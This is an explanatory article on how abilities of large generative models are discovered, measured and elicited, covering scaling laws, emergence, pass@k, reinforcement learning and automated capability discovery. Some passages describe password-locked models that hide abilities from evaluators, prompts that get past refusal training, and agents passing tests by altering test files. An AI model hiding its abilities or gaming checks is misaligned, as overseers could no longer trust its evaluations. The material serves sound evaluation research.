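# How new abilities of large generative models are discovered and judged to be useful

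## Background: why a model's abilities have to be discovered

Large generative models are computer programs that produce text, images, video or other data after training on very large collections of such material. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products that run on them. Text models are trained to predict what comes next, and no developer lists in advance everything the finished program will be able to do. People found by testing and using these models that they could translate, do arithmetic, summarise documents and write software. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the specifics of what a new model can do as "discovered, not designed". That is slightly overstated for current models, since developers now deliberately train them for mathematics, coding and work with tools. But developers still find out only afterwards how well that training worked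 and what else the model learned.

### How developers make a model

A language model works on tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Given some text, it calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The calculation uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the developer feeds text through the model while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Nobody enters facts or grammar rules by hand. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

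Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, and lower is better. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, the loss on that token is −ln(0.5), or about 0.69. At a probability of 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. Developers track the average loss over a large body of text, preferably text outside the training data. A related measure is perplexity, which *Agentic Large Language Models*, a university textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines as the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among seven tokens.

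Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then fine-tune it on a smaller collection of example requests with good responses. Reinforcement learning usually comes next. The model produces its own answers, and a reward signal strengthens whatever led to the better ones. The signal may come from human preferences, often through a second model that approximates the raters' judgements. For mathematics and code, a checking program can supply the reward instead. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a verifier that returns +1 or −1 for each attempt.

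The boundary between pretraining and these later stages has become less clear. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) report in the NVIDIA study *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that frontier models now go through a "midtraining" stage between the two. Their own version uses hundreds of billions of tokens, mostly from software engineering (code repositories, proposed changes, build logs), with a small share of recorded agent work. They add that developers have published little about how they build this stage, which makes it hard for outsiders to trace an ability to its cause.

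Users give the finished model a prompt, which is an instruction or question in ordinary language. The parameters no longer change, although a prompt that contains a few worked examples can still show the model how to do a task. Many current models also write out a chain of intermediate reasoning before they answer, which takes more computation. An agent is a model run in a loop by a surrounding program, which van Duijn and colleagues call the harness. The harness builds the prompts, runs the tools that the model requests, such as a web search or a piece of code, and feeds the results back to the model until the task is finished. Earlier progress came largely from bigger pretraining runs. Since January 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it has come increasingly from post-training (everything after pretraining) and from extra computation at the time of use.

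### Scaling laws

Pretraining is nevertheless the stage that researchers can forecast best. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. They found that loss falls along a simple curve as the scale of a training run grows, whether one counts scale in parameters, data or computation ("compute"). For compute C, the law in its simplest form is

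L(C) = aC^(−b)

where L is the loss, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results. Kaplan and colleagues put b at about 0.050 for training runs that make the best use of their compute. Ten times the compute then multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. A model that starts at a loss of 3.00 would reach 2.67 with ten times the compute, 2.38 with a hundred times, 2.12 with a thousand times and 1.89 with ten thousand times. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The fall is smooth, in that every tenfold increase brings the same proportional gain, and it is very slow.

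Later work added a floor. Text is never fully predictable, since several continuations of a sentence may be equally reasonable, so loss cannot fall to zero. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated a well-known formula of this type from 2022 and obtained

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

with N parameters and D training tokens. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens the formula gives a loss of about 1.97. Ten times as many of each, which means roughly a hundred times the compute, gives about 1.89. The part of the loss above the floor has shrunk by more than half, while the total has dropped by about 4%.

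These formulas are fits to data, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the law as a local empirical model that can change from one training regime to another. The law also holds only for well-tuned models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) saw no law when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each model size, but they obtained an accurate one with 256. Under good conditions, the formulas can predict the performance of much larger models. Liu, in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy*, recalls that OpenAI predicted the performance of GPT-4 from runs that used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute.

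Reinforcement learning scales differently. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri and colleagues (2025) plotted the share of problems a model solves against the logarithm of compute. An S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off, fitted better than a power law. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found such fits highly reliable for mathematics up to about twice the compute already used, but more erratic for coding and planning. That range is far shorter than the factor of ten thousand for loss, though the comparison is rough because a success rate and a loss are different quantities. Still, it suggests that recent gains come increasingly from the part of the process that developers can forecast less well.

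### Predictable in general, unpredictable in particular

Developers cannot work out what a model will be able to do from a forecast of its loss alone. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, argues that the general performance of large models is highly predictable. Loss falls as resources grow, and results on many tasks tend, loosely and on average, to improve as it falls. Specific abilities, the inputs that bring them out and the outputs that follow are not predictable in the same way. The paper also argues that companies have good reason to build models whose particular abilities they cannot foresee, because they can calculate the cost of a better model in advance, which makes the investment less risky.

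Developers measure particular abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One benchmark, MMLU, is a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge on which guessing yields 25%. Every version of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on it, and the version with 280 billion scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compare this result with one from OpenAI's GPT-3, whose accuracy at three-digit addition rose from under 1% in its smaller versions to 80% in the largest.

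The overall loss can fall smoothly even when performance on individual tasks jumps. They explain that any one task is a tiny slice of the model's output probability distribution, so it can change quickly while the whole hardly moves. Suppose one kind of task accounts for one in every million tokens of the text developers use to measure loss, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5, which is very poor, to 0, which is perfect. The average loss falls by 0.000005. In the example above, a tenfold increase in compute lowered the average by 0.33, so nobody could spot the new ability on the loss curve.

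Ganguli and colleagues compare model performance with the weather, where single days are harder to predict than seasonal averages. Later measurements fit the comparison. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) cites several studies in which averages over many tasks were more predictable than many of the individual scores, and in its own tests, scores on eight common benchmarks also varied much more than loss did. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier count in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. The analogy shows that an average can be predictable even when its parts are not, but it does not explain why a particular ability should appear abruptly. Ganguli and colleagues concede that it is not clear when or why this happens.

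Lourie and colleagues rely on evidence that models which reach the same loss after pretraining on the same data have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size or design. If so, loss determines what a model pretrained on that data can do, but developers can use it to predict a model's capabilities only if someone has already trained a model to that loss and tested it. When a model reaches a lower loss than any earlier one, there is no tested model to compare it with, so its developer cannot tell from the loss what it will be able to do in practice.

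### Abilities that nobody has asked for

Developers can train a model and measure its loss without knowing everything it can do, because a generative model accepts any input. An ability can remain unknown until somebody happens to type a request that calls for it. Ganguli and colleagues illustrate this with AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play. Players found inputs that led it to discuss any topic they liked, which in effect gave them general access to GPT-3. The example shows that a model can do things outside the purpose of the product it is used in. It is weaker evidence that abilities can remain unknown, since much of what the players reached was already familiar from GPT-3 itself.

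In one experiment, researchers took records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and asked language models to predict who would reoffend, though they believe nobody should use such models for this task. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, an algorithm built for the purpose. Both are poor predictors. When the prompt mentioned race, the model wrongly labelled Black defendants as future reoffenders 2.21 times as often as white defendants, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The model's predictive ability had grown with model size without anyone intending it, and it was discovered because the researchers thought to test for it.

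Even a clear request may produce an unforeseen output. When asked to say something offensive, the same group's assistant listed offences by other AI systems, some of which it had invented. Tests before release can cover only a small part of the possible requests and outputs, and as CSET observes, no method can predict an ability that nobody thought to measure.

### Four meanings of "jump"

People who disagree about whether an ability "jumped" are often comparing different things. The word can refer to a change across model sizes, within one training run, across release dates or in users' experience. The same ability can change suddenly in one of these and gradually in another.

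To compare models of different sizes, a researcher gives the same test to several finished models that differ mainly in scale and plots the score against size. The Gopher and GPT-3 results came from comparisons of this kind. In 2022, Wei and colleagues defined an "emergent ability" in the same terms, as one that is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. CSET warns that "emergence" has an older and wider meaning in the study of complex systems, where it covers any behaviour of a whole that is hard to work out from its parts. In that sense every ability of a neural network is emergent, whether or not it appeared suddenly.

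Within one training run, the researcher tests a single model repeatedly as training proceeds. The standard example is "grokking", which van Duijn and colleagues illustrate with modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. A network first memorises the sums in its training data and fails on new ones. Much later, with no additional data, it begins to solve the new ones. Someone who tested only the finished network could not tell that the change had been abrupt.

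Customers and journalists go by release dates. But successive products may differ in size, training data, reinforcement learning and harness all at once, so it is hard to tell which change caused a large improvement. OpenAI's o1 did much better at mathematics than earlier models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* links the gains of such systems to training in explicit reasoning and to longer computation per answer, neither of which would appear in a plot of score against model size.

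Users experience a jump in ability when a model becomes good enough to rely on for some piece of work. CSET notes that people gain little from a model that comes close to doing a task but still fails, so steady progress may go unnoticed for a long time and then seem sudden. A better harness can also produce this jump without any change to the model. Conversely, a model's test scores may rise sharply while the people who work with it notice little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" because test results before release do not reliably predict how useful a model will be in real settings.

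Even when loss falls smoothly as models grow, the improvement can look like a sudden jump to someone who sees only a few models. The largest model in the 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues had 1.5 billion parameters, and later that year OpenAI presented GPT-3 with 175 billion. The study's formula, in which loss is proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.076, predicts that such an increase lowers loss by about 30%. Someone who had seen only those two models would see that reduction as a single step.

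## What it means for a model to have an ability

GPT-3's score of 80% on three-digit addition depended on how OpenAI asked the questions. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists the score among the results of few-shot prompting, in which a few solved examples precede the new question. A different prompt, a calculator or a second attempt could have produced a different score from the same parameters, so whether GPT-3 "can add" depends on which of these the tester allows. This choice matters because developers decide whether to release a model partly based on what they believe it cannot do.

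### Ability under stated conditions

Researchers can usefully measure an ability as what a model can do on a kind of task under stated conditions, including the prompt, any examples in it, the tools and the amount of computation allowed. A complete claim also includes how many attempts the model gets, who or what selects among its answers, and whether anyone may train it further. For example, a more precise version of "GPT-3 can add" is "GPT-3 gets 80% of three-digit sums right at the first attempt, given a few solved examples and no calculator".

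*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) offers a formal version. A model M has an ability if

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ

where m is the score on question q with prompt p, E is the average over a whole range of questions and prompts, and τ is a baseline that the model must clearly beat. The result must also survive small changes of wording. Averaging over questions guards against accidents. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a single failed item may reflect unstable generation, an ambiguous question or a fault in the program that reads the answer.

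Averaging over prompts is more debatable. Suppose a model scores 90% with one prompt and 0% with nine others. Its average of 9% is roughly what a user who picks a prompt at random will get, but a user who has found the good prompt will get 90%. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes between exhibiting an ability and possessing it. A model exhibits an ability if it gives high-quality answers across representative inputs, and possesses it if it would do so with some "reasonable" prompt. A prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the ability itself. In a test of French vocabulary, for example, the prompt can tell the model to imitate a professional translator but can't include a French–English dictionary.

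### Performance, disposition and memory

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has an ability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". They use the word in a thin sense that implies no will or intention. A model tries to add when addition is the best explanation of its output. Their account separates competence from performance, so a model can fail at a task and still have the ability, just as an expert who can tell Ming vases from forgeries may fail in a badly lit room without losing that expertise.

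The account also distinguishes an ability from the disposition to use it. Developers use human preferences to train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Suppose such a model attempts 2% of the harmful requests it receives and succeeds in 90% of those attempts. Its observed success rate is 1.8%, but anyone who gets around the refusals can expect a rate near 90%. Harding and Sharadin argue that this training usually leaves the underlying ability intact, since special prompts get past it and a little further training undoes it. Their definition would be harder to defend if the refusals ever became perfect. Most people would then say the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried.

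A model can also answer correctly without using the ability being tested. GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect questions, so its score on them was poor evidence of causal reasoning. BERT, an earlier language model, did well on tests of logical inference largely by using shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance dropped when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts failed.

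Harding and Sharadin propose a test for such cases. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", the tester changes 23 to 24, and a model that adds should change its answer. The tester then replaces the plus sign with the word "plus", and the answer should stay the same. A model instructed to always output 57 would fail the first check. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that the test cannot distinguish two procedures that agree on every input, and that in translation almost any change to the text should change the answer.

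### Hard cases

Consider a model that solves a problem once in every 1,000 attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over a set of problems. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, this chance is 63% after 1,000 attempts and 95% after 3,000. A user with a reliable checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, can pick out the successful attempt. The ability then belongs to the combination of the model, the checker and the number of attempts the user can make. Without a checker, a user who picks one of the 1,000 answers at random will be right about 0.1% of the time.

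If any chance of success counted as an ability, the notion of ability would be almost empty. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that emits tokens at random, which would count as able to write anything because every possible text has some tiny chance of appearing. But dismissing rare successes would overlook what someone could achieve by paying for many attempts and checking the results. An intruder who attacks a computer system often needs no separate checker, since the attack either gets in or does not. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) avoids a yes-or-no answer by setting two thresholds, one below which success is practically impossible and a higher one above which it is reliable. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would normally fall between them.

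McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) measured how much models gain from having their answers checked. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, they let six models submit answers repeatedly to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Resubmission raised scores by 25.2 percentage points when the researchers told the models whether each answer was correct, and by 9.3 points when they told them only that it had been saved. Even the 9.3-point gain overstates what to expect in unaided use, because the researchers gave credit if any submission was right. When they counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most of the benchmarks they tried.

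A model can also have an ability that it hides from evaluators. Greenblatt and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that could write code to answer well when the prompt contained a password and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They made similar models for mathematics, multiple-choice questions and critiquing faulty code. The password is a short string that contains no programming knowledge, so the ability must be in the model's parameters. By their definition, the model has the ability even though an evaluator without the password sees only weak performance.

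If evaluators treated a dangerous ability as absent because only a particular prompt unlocks it, they would certify as harmless a model that becomes capable when someone types that prompt. But if they count every ability that some prompt could unlock, no finite search through prompts can prove that a model lacks one. Greenblatt and colleagues accept this consequence.

Harding and Sharadin's definition excludes abilities that appear only after fine-tuning, because they regard the fine-tuned model as a new model. They add that if very little training is enough, this is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability, and they suggest using the amount of computation needed to measure how hard the ability is to bring out. Excluding fine-tuning is sensible for a model that customers can reach only through a company's website and cannot train, but it is a mistake for a model whose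 parameters are public, because anyone can train it. Allowing unlimited training would also be a mistake, because anything a developer could eventually teach the model would count as an ability it already has. A claim that a model has an ability should therefore state how much training is allowed, just as it should state the number of attempts in the once-in-1,000 case.

### How far elicitation changes the result

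Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it has. Its best-known early success was chain-of-thought prompting, which gets the model to write out intermediate steps before the answer. In 2022 researchers found that the instruction "Let's think step by step" could have a similar effect without any solved examples. According to Wei and colleagues, chain-of-thought prompting began to help with mathematical word problems at 68 billion parameters in Google's LaMDA, and with questions that need several steps of general reasoning at 62 billion in its PaLM. The version without examples began to help at 175 billion in GPT-3. In smaller models the technique either didn't help or made results worse. Tests of the large models without it would therefore have underestimated them, even though tests on small models alone would have given no reason to use it.

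Fine-tuning can reveal more of a model's ability than prompting. Because Greenblatt and colleagues knew which abilities were hidden in the password-locked models, they could measure how much fine-tuning recovered without the password. On tasks with long answers, such as code and mathematics, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. Demonstrations from a mediocre model recovered only part of the ability, no matter how many the researchers used.

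Reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, also recovered most of the coding ability. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model imitated a very weak model and so rarely produced a correct solution to reward. These locks are artificial, and an ability hidden for other reasons may be harder to reach. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards.

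An agent's performance depends heavily on its harness, which many researchers call a scaffold. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five recent models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants that involve web searches and reading files. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder tasks varied by 28 percentage points between harnesses when attempts spoiled by a software defect were excluded, and by 14 points when they were counted as failures. The simplest harness also had a somewhat different set of tools, so not all of the difference comes from how the harnesses organised the work. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness, but the results did not support this. He also cites an earlier comparison in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2% with a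 great deal.

A larger computing budget raises scores much more on some tests than on others. When McFadyen and colleagues raised the limit on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, from 1 million to 10 million tokens per attempt, scores rose by an average of 11.7 points. They used only 12 problems, though, and the gain varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, going from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added 11.9 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software test that evaluators already run with large budgets, nearly doubling the limit added 0.3 points. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may increasingly understate what the best models can do.

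Published results often omit such details. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, warns that prompt quality, random sampling settings and the choice of a model as judge can lower a measured ability, even when a paper discloses the conditions the audit checks for.

The effect of post-training also varies with the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with the best post-trained models built on similar amounts of pretraining compute. The base models scored nearly as well as the post-trained ones on MMLU-Pro, which relies heavily on knowledge, but far worse on hard mathematics and on following instructions. The comparison alone cannot show whether post-training taught the models mathematics or brought out what they had already learned.

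### Does reinforcement learning create abilities or bring them out?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checkable problems. To test whether training had added new abilities, they used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised first-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. The base models also assigned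 high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model find solutions more reliably but does not give it fundamentally new ones.

The mechanics of the training make this plausible. In a common method called GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group average:

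advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.65, and each failure's is about −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the advantages are zero, so the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has a 0.8% chance of succeeding at least once in a group of eight.

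Later work supports the view that much of the improvement lies in a few choices. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, used 120 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, on which reinforcement learning had raised a small model's accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. They let the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain alone. The base model could evidently write most of each solution, but it could not make the decisive choices, because accuracy reached only 14.7% when the researchers used its own first choice at the positions of disagreement. Training added those choices, whether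 or not one calls them an ability.

Other experiments have trained models to do things their base versions could not. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for problems that a model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, trained it on a teacher's solutions to a small number of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, the models solved on average 9.8 percentage points more of the test problems within 256 attempts than the base models did, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share by 0.5 points. This does not show that rewards alone would have produced the gain, because the models also learned from the teacher's solutions, and Yue and colleagues had found that training on a stronger model's solutions extends what a model can solve.

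*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) is harder to explain away because it used partial credit instead of a teacher. It trained a small model on programming tasks that the model had never solved in a large number of samples. The model was first rewarded for the share of tests its program passed, and then only for passing all of them. Its success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 training steps, then rose suddenly and ended near 100%. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models learned to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. They then solved problems with more numbers and with forms of expression not seen in training.

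*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* argues that reinforcement learning can build new abilities out of sub-tasks that a model can already solve. This can be reconciled with the view that training only sharpens skills the model already has. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model solves the whole problem about 60% of the time. The model could already do each step some of the time, but for a user who gets one attempt, solving the whole problem is a new ability.

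The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, while partial credit or a few demonstrations can enable it to solve problems that its base version almost never solves. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. Yue and colleagues suggest that larger-scale training, or training in which a model acts and sees the results over many turns, might produce different results.

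### What successes and failures prove

A single verified success shows that a model can produce a solution under the conditions of the test, though measuring its reliability takes more trials. Failures are weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the success rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, but only for that prompt, harness and budget. Greenblatt and colleagues, for example, had difficulty using reinforcement learning to bring out an ability they knew their locked mathematics model had.

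A model's failure at a task is stronger evidence that it lacks an ability when testers have tried harder to draw that ability out. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations is one of the stronger ways to do this, but a failure shows less if the demonstrations are poor. Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues think their own results with mediocre demonstrations are a reason to conclude less from such a test. The problem is worse when a model may surpass human experts, because nobody can then write demonstrations at its level.

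Success needs checking too, because the model may have seen the answers in its training data or exploited the scorer. An agent with access to the test files, for example, could pass a programming task by altering the tests or writing the expected outputs into its program. In mathematics, a scorer that checks only the final number will also accept a lucky guess, which becomes more likely with hundreds of attempts per problem. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that their base model had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school-level word problems. On a much harder competition, they found one for five of the six problems they could judge, and a seventh was too unclear to judge.

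## How new abilities are found

Before anyone can measure an ability, somebody has to think of trying a task that requires it. Sometimes a researcher lists tasks in advance or has another model invent them. Quite often a customer types an odd request and posts the result.

### Users: GPT-3 and computer code

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020 and began giving selected outsiders access that summer. On 13 July Sharif Shameem, a web developer, posted that it could write the code for parts of a web page. In posts reproduced by AIhub, he explained that he had put only two worked examples in the prompt. He could then ask for "a button that looks like a watermelon" and get one. Gwern's *GPT 3*, a catalogue of what early users found, lists this next to the discovery that the model could match emoji with plausible colour codes. The games programmer John Carmack called the discovery that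 GPT-3 could code "almost accidental", according to MIT Technology Review's article *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*.

These demonstrations came about two months after the paper, but OpenAI may have known about the ability earlier. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that OpenAI's early investigation had shown that GPT-3 could write simple programs from short descriptions, although nobody had trained it specifically for that.

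OpenAI wrote HumanEval, a set of Python problems, to measure how often a model can write a working program from a description of a function. GPT-3 solved 0% of them. That doesn't discredit the demonstrations, since Shameem had supplied examples and some of the problems resemble simple job-interview questions, which are harder than coding a button. But nobody could have guessed the figure from the posts. OpenAI also followed up the discovery by fine-tuning a GPT model on public code, and the resulting model, Codex, solved 28.8%. GPT-J, an open model with only 6 billion parameters, solved 11.4%. Its training data included code, so the choice of data evidently mattered a great deal.

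### Task suites

A more systematic approach is to write many tasks in advance and run them on every new model. For BIG-bench (2022), hundreds of researchers contributed more than 200 tasks. They aimed for tasks they believed current models could not do, so that running the suite on later models would reveal new abilities. Researchers can also run the same tasks on older models to estimate when an ability first appeared. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) used the BIG-bench results to study forecasting.

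A test suite can reveal only the abilities that its contributors thought of, and only as far as its standard prompts bring them out. It also produces false discoveries. Suppose a model has none of the 200 abilities tested, but on each task it has a 5% chance of scoring well enough by luck to look competent. It will then appear to have about ten of them. If the testers repeat those ten tasks with fresh questions, an average of 0.5 false discoveries will remain.

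### A sweep of one video model

*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a deliberate search for abilities in one new model, the video generator Veo 3. The researchers worked at Google DeepMind, whose parent company sells Veo 3. Language models had learned many language tasks from predicting text, so the researchers asked whether a model trained to produce video had learned many visual tasks in the same way. They gave Veo 3 a picture as the first frame and a written instruction, and it generated an eight-second video. To find the edges in a photograph, for example, they asked for all edges to turn into black outlines and for everything else to fade away.

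They tried each of 62 tasks 12 times and judged for themselves how many of the videos solved the task. The table below shows a selection of the results. Its last column gives the range of true success rates that fit each result with 95% confidence, if the attempts are independent.

| Task | Successes in 12 attempts | Compatible success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpen a blurred photograph | 12 | 74–100% |
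| Outline the edges in a photograph | 11 | 62–100% |
| Complete a 4×4 Sudoku | 8 | 35–90% |
| Drive a robot to a marked area | 7 | 28–85% |
| Colour each object in a scene separately | 4 | 10–65% |
| Lead a mouse through a maze to cheese | 2 | 2–48% |
| Pop numbered bubbles in order | 1 | 0–38% |

Wiedemer and colleagues take any success rate above zero to suggest that the model has the ability, and a rate near one to show that it is reliable. This standard is generous because one success in 12 attempts can be luck on tasks with few possible outcomes. Most of the tests also repeated a single picture, so they show little about performance on other pictures.

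The researchers therefore measured seven tasks more carefully, which brought the total to 18,384 videos. Veo 3 found a valid path through 78% of 5×5 mazes within ten attempts, compared with 14% for its predecessor, Veo 2. If the attempts are independent, 78% corresponds to a success rate of at least 14% per attempt. Veo 3 performed below chance on visual analogies that required reflecting or rotating an object. A specialised program detected edges better than Veo 3, scoring 0.90 against 0.77.

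Scores depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When Veo 3 was asked to complete a symmetrical pattern, the best and worst of ten prompts differed by 40 percentage points for recognisable shapes and by 64 for random patterns. Veo also tends to keep a scene moving after it has solved the task, which spoils the last frame. Putting a spinning colour wheel in a corner of the picture, where the movement did no harm, helped. The researchers regard all their scores as a lower bound on what the model can do.

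The researchers were less certain which part of the system had the abilities. Google's software passes each prompt through a language model that rewrites it, and this model may well have solved the Sudoku. The researchers checked that a language model on its own, given the picture, could not reliably solve the mazes, the symmetry puzzles or the robot task.

Google announced Veo 3 in May 2025 and released it in July. The study appeared in September, so most of these abilities went unreported for two to four months. Some had existed for longer in a weaker form. Veo 2, announced in December 2024, could solve a few of the mazes.

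### One model inventing tasks for another

People run out of ideas and time, so Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". Their program keeps an archive of tasks, starting with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting word for word. In each round, the scientist reads a random sample of the archive and writes a new family of tasks as Python code, with instructions and a scoring rule. The rule checks the response automatically if the task has one right answer, and otherwise uses GPT-4o to judge it.

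The scientist next checks its proposed task for errors, sees how easily the subject solves it and adjusts the difficulty. The program finds the most similar tasks in the archive, and the scientist discards the proposed task unless it is interestingly different from them. The subject then attempts each remaining task several times. The program records consistent success as an ability and consistent failure as a failure mode.

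With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 tasks in 25 groups, at about ten cents per task. About a fifth of the proposals still passed the novelty filter at the end, so the search was still finding new tasks. GPT-4o had by then been on the market for about nine months. It solved a new variant of Einstein's riddle, a logic puzzle, with 17 clues, but failed at tasks that most people would find trivial. When asked to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each one and replace "dog" with "cat", it did not replace "dog".

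The filter compares each task with the archive, not with what people already know about the model, so not all of the 1,330 new tasks are discoveries. For example, the themes included Sudoku and debugging, which would not have been surprising in 2025.

Lu and colleagues asked people to check the results, and they considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. To compare the automatic scores with human judgements, the researchers used the F1 score:

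F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Here P is the share of answers passed by the automatic scorer that people also passed, and R is the share of answers passed by people that the scorer also passed. F1 was 0.86 overall but lower on tasks that people rated very difficult, and the scorer was somewhat too lenient. The lower F1 on very difficult tasks is a drawback because difficult tasks are the most interesting ones in a search for new abilities.

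One success the paper highlights shows the problem. The task is to identify a solid object from descriptions of its front, side and top views. As worded, the front view is 7 units high, with a 3-unit triangle on top of a 4-unit square, but the side view is 5 units high. No object fits both descriptions, yet GPT-4o's answer, a square pyramid, counted as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

The choice of scientist also affected which tasks the search found. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 replaced GPT-4o as the scientist, it produced 2,873 tasks for GPT-4o, in 46 groups. They covered many of the same topics but included more unusual requests, such as designing a language for an aquatic species that navigates by echo. Lu and colleagues recommend using several models as scientists and see the method as a supplement to existing tests.

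### Testing before release

Developers have good reason to look for new abilities, especially dangerous ones, before customers find them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes several common procedures. These usually begin with experts in a field working out what could go wrong. In a relative assessment, the developer compares the new model with an earlier one that it has already judged safe. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks, for example, the developer infers that it poses no greater biological risk. In a bottleneck assessment, testers check for a specific ability that a threat depends on. Both methods start from a list of feared abilities, so they are poorly suited to finding abilities that aren't on it.

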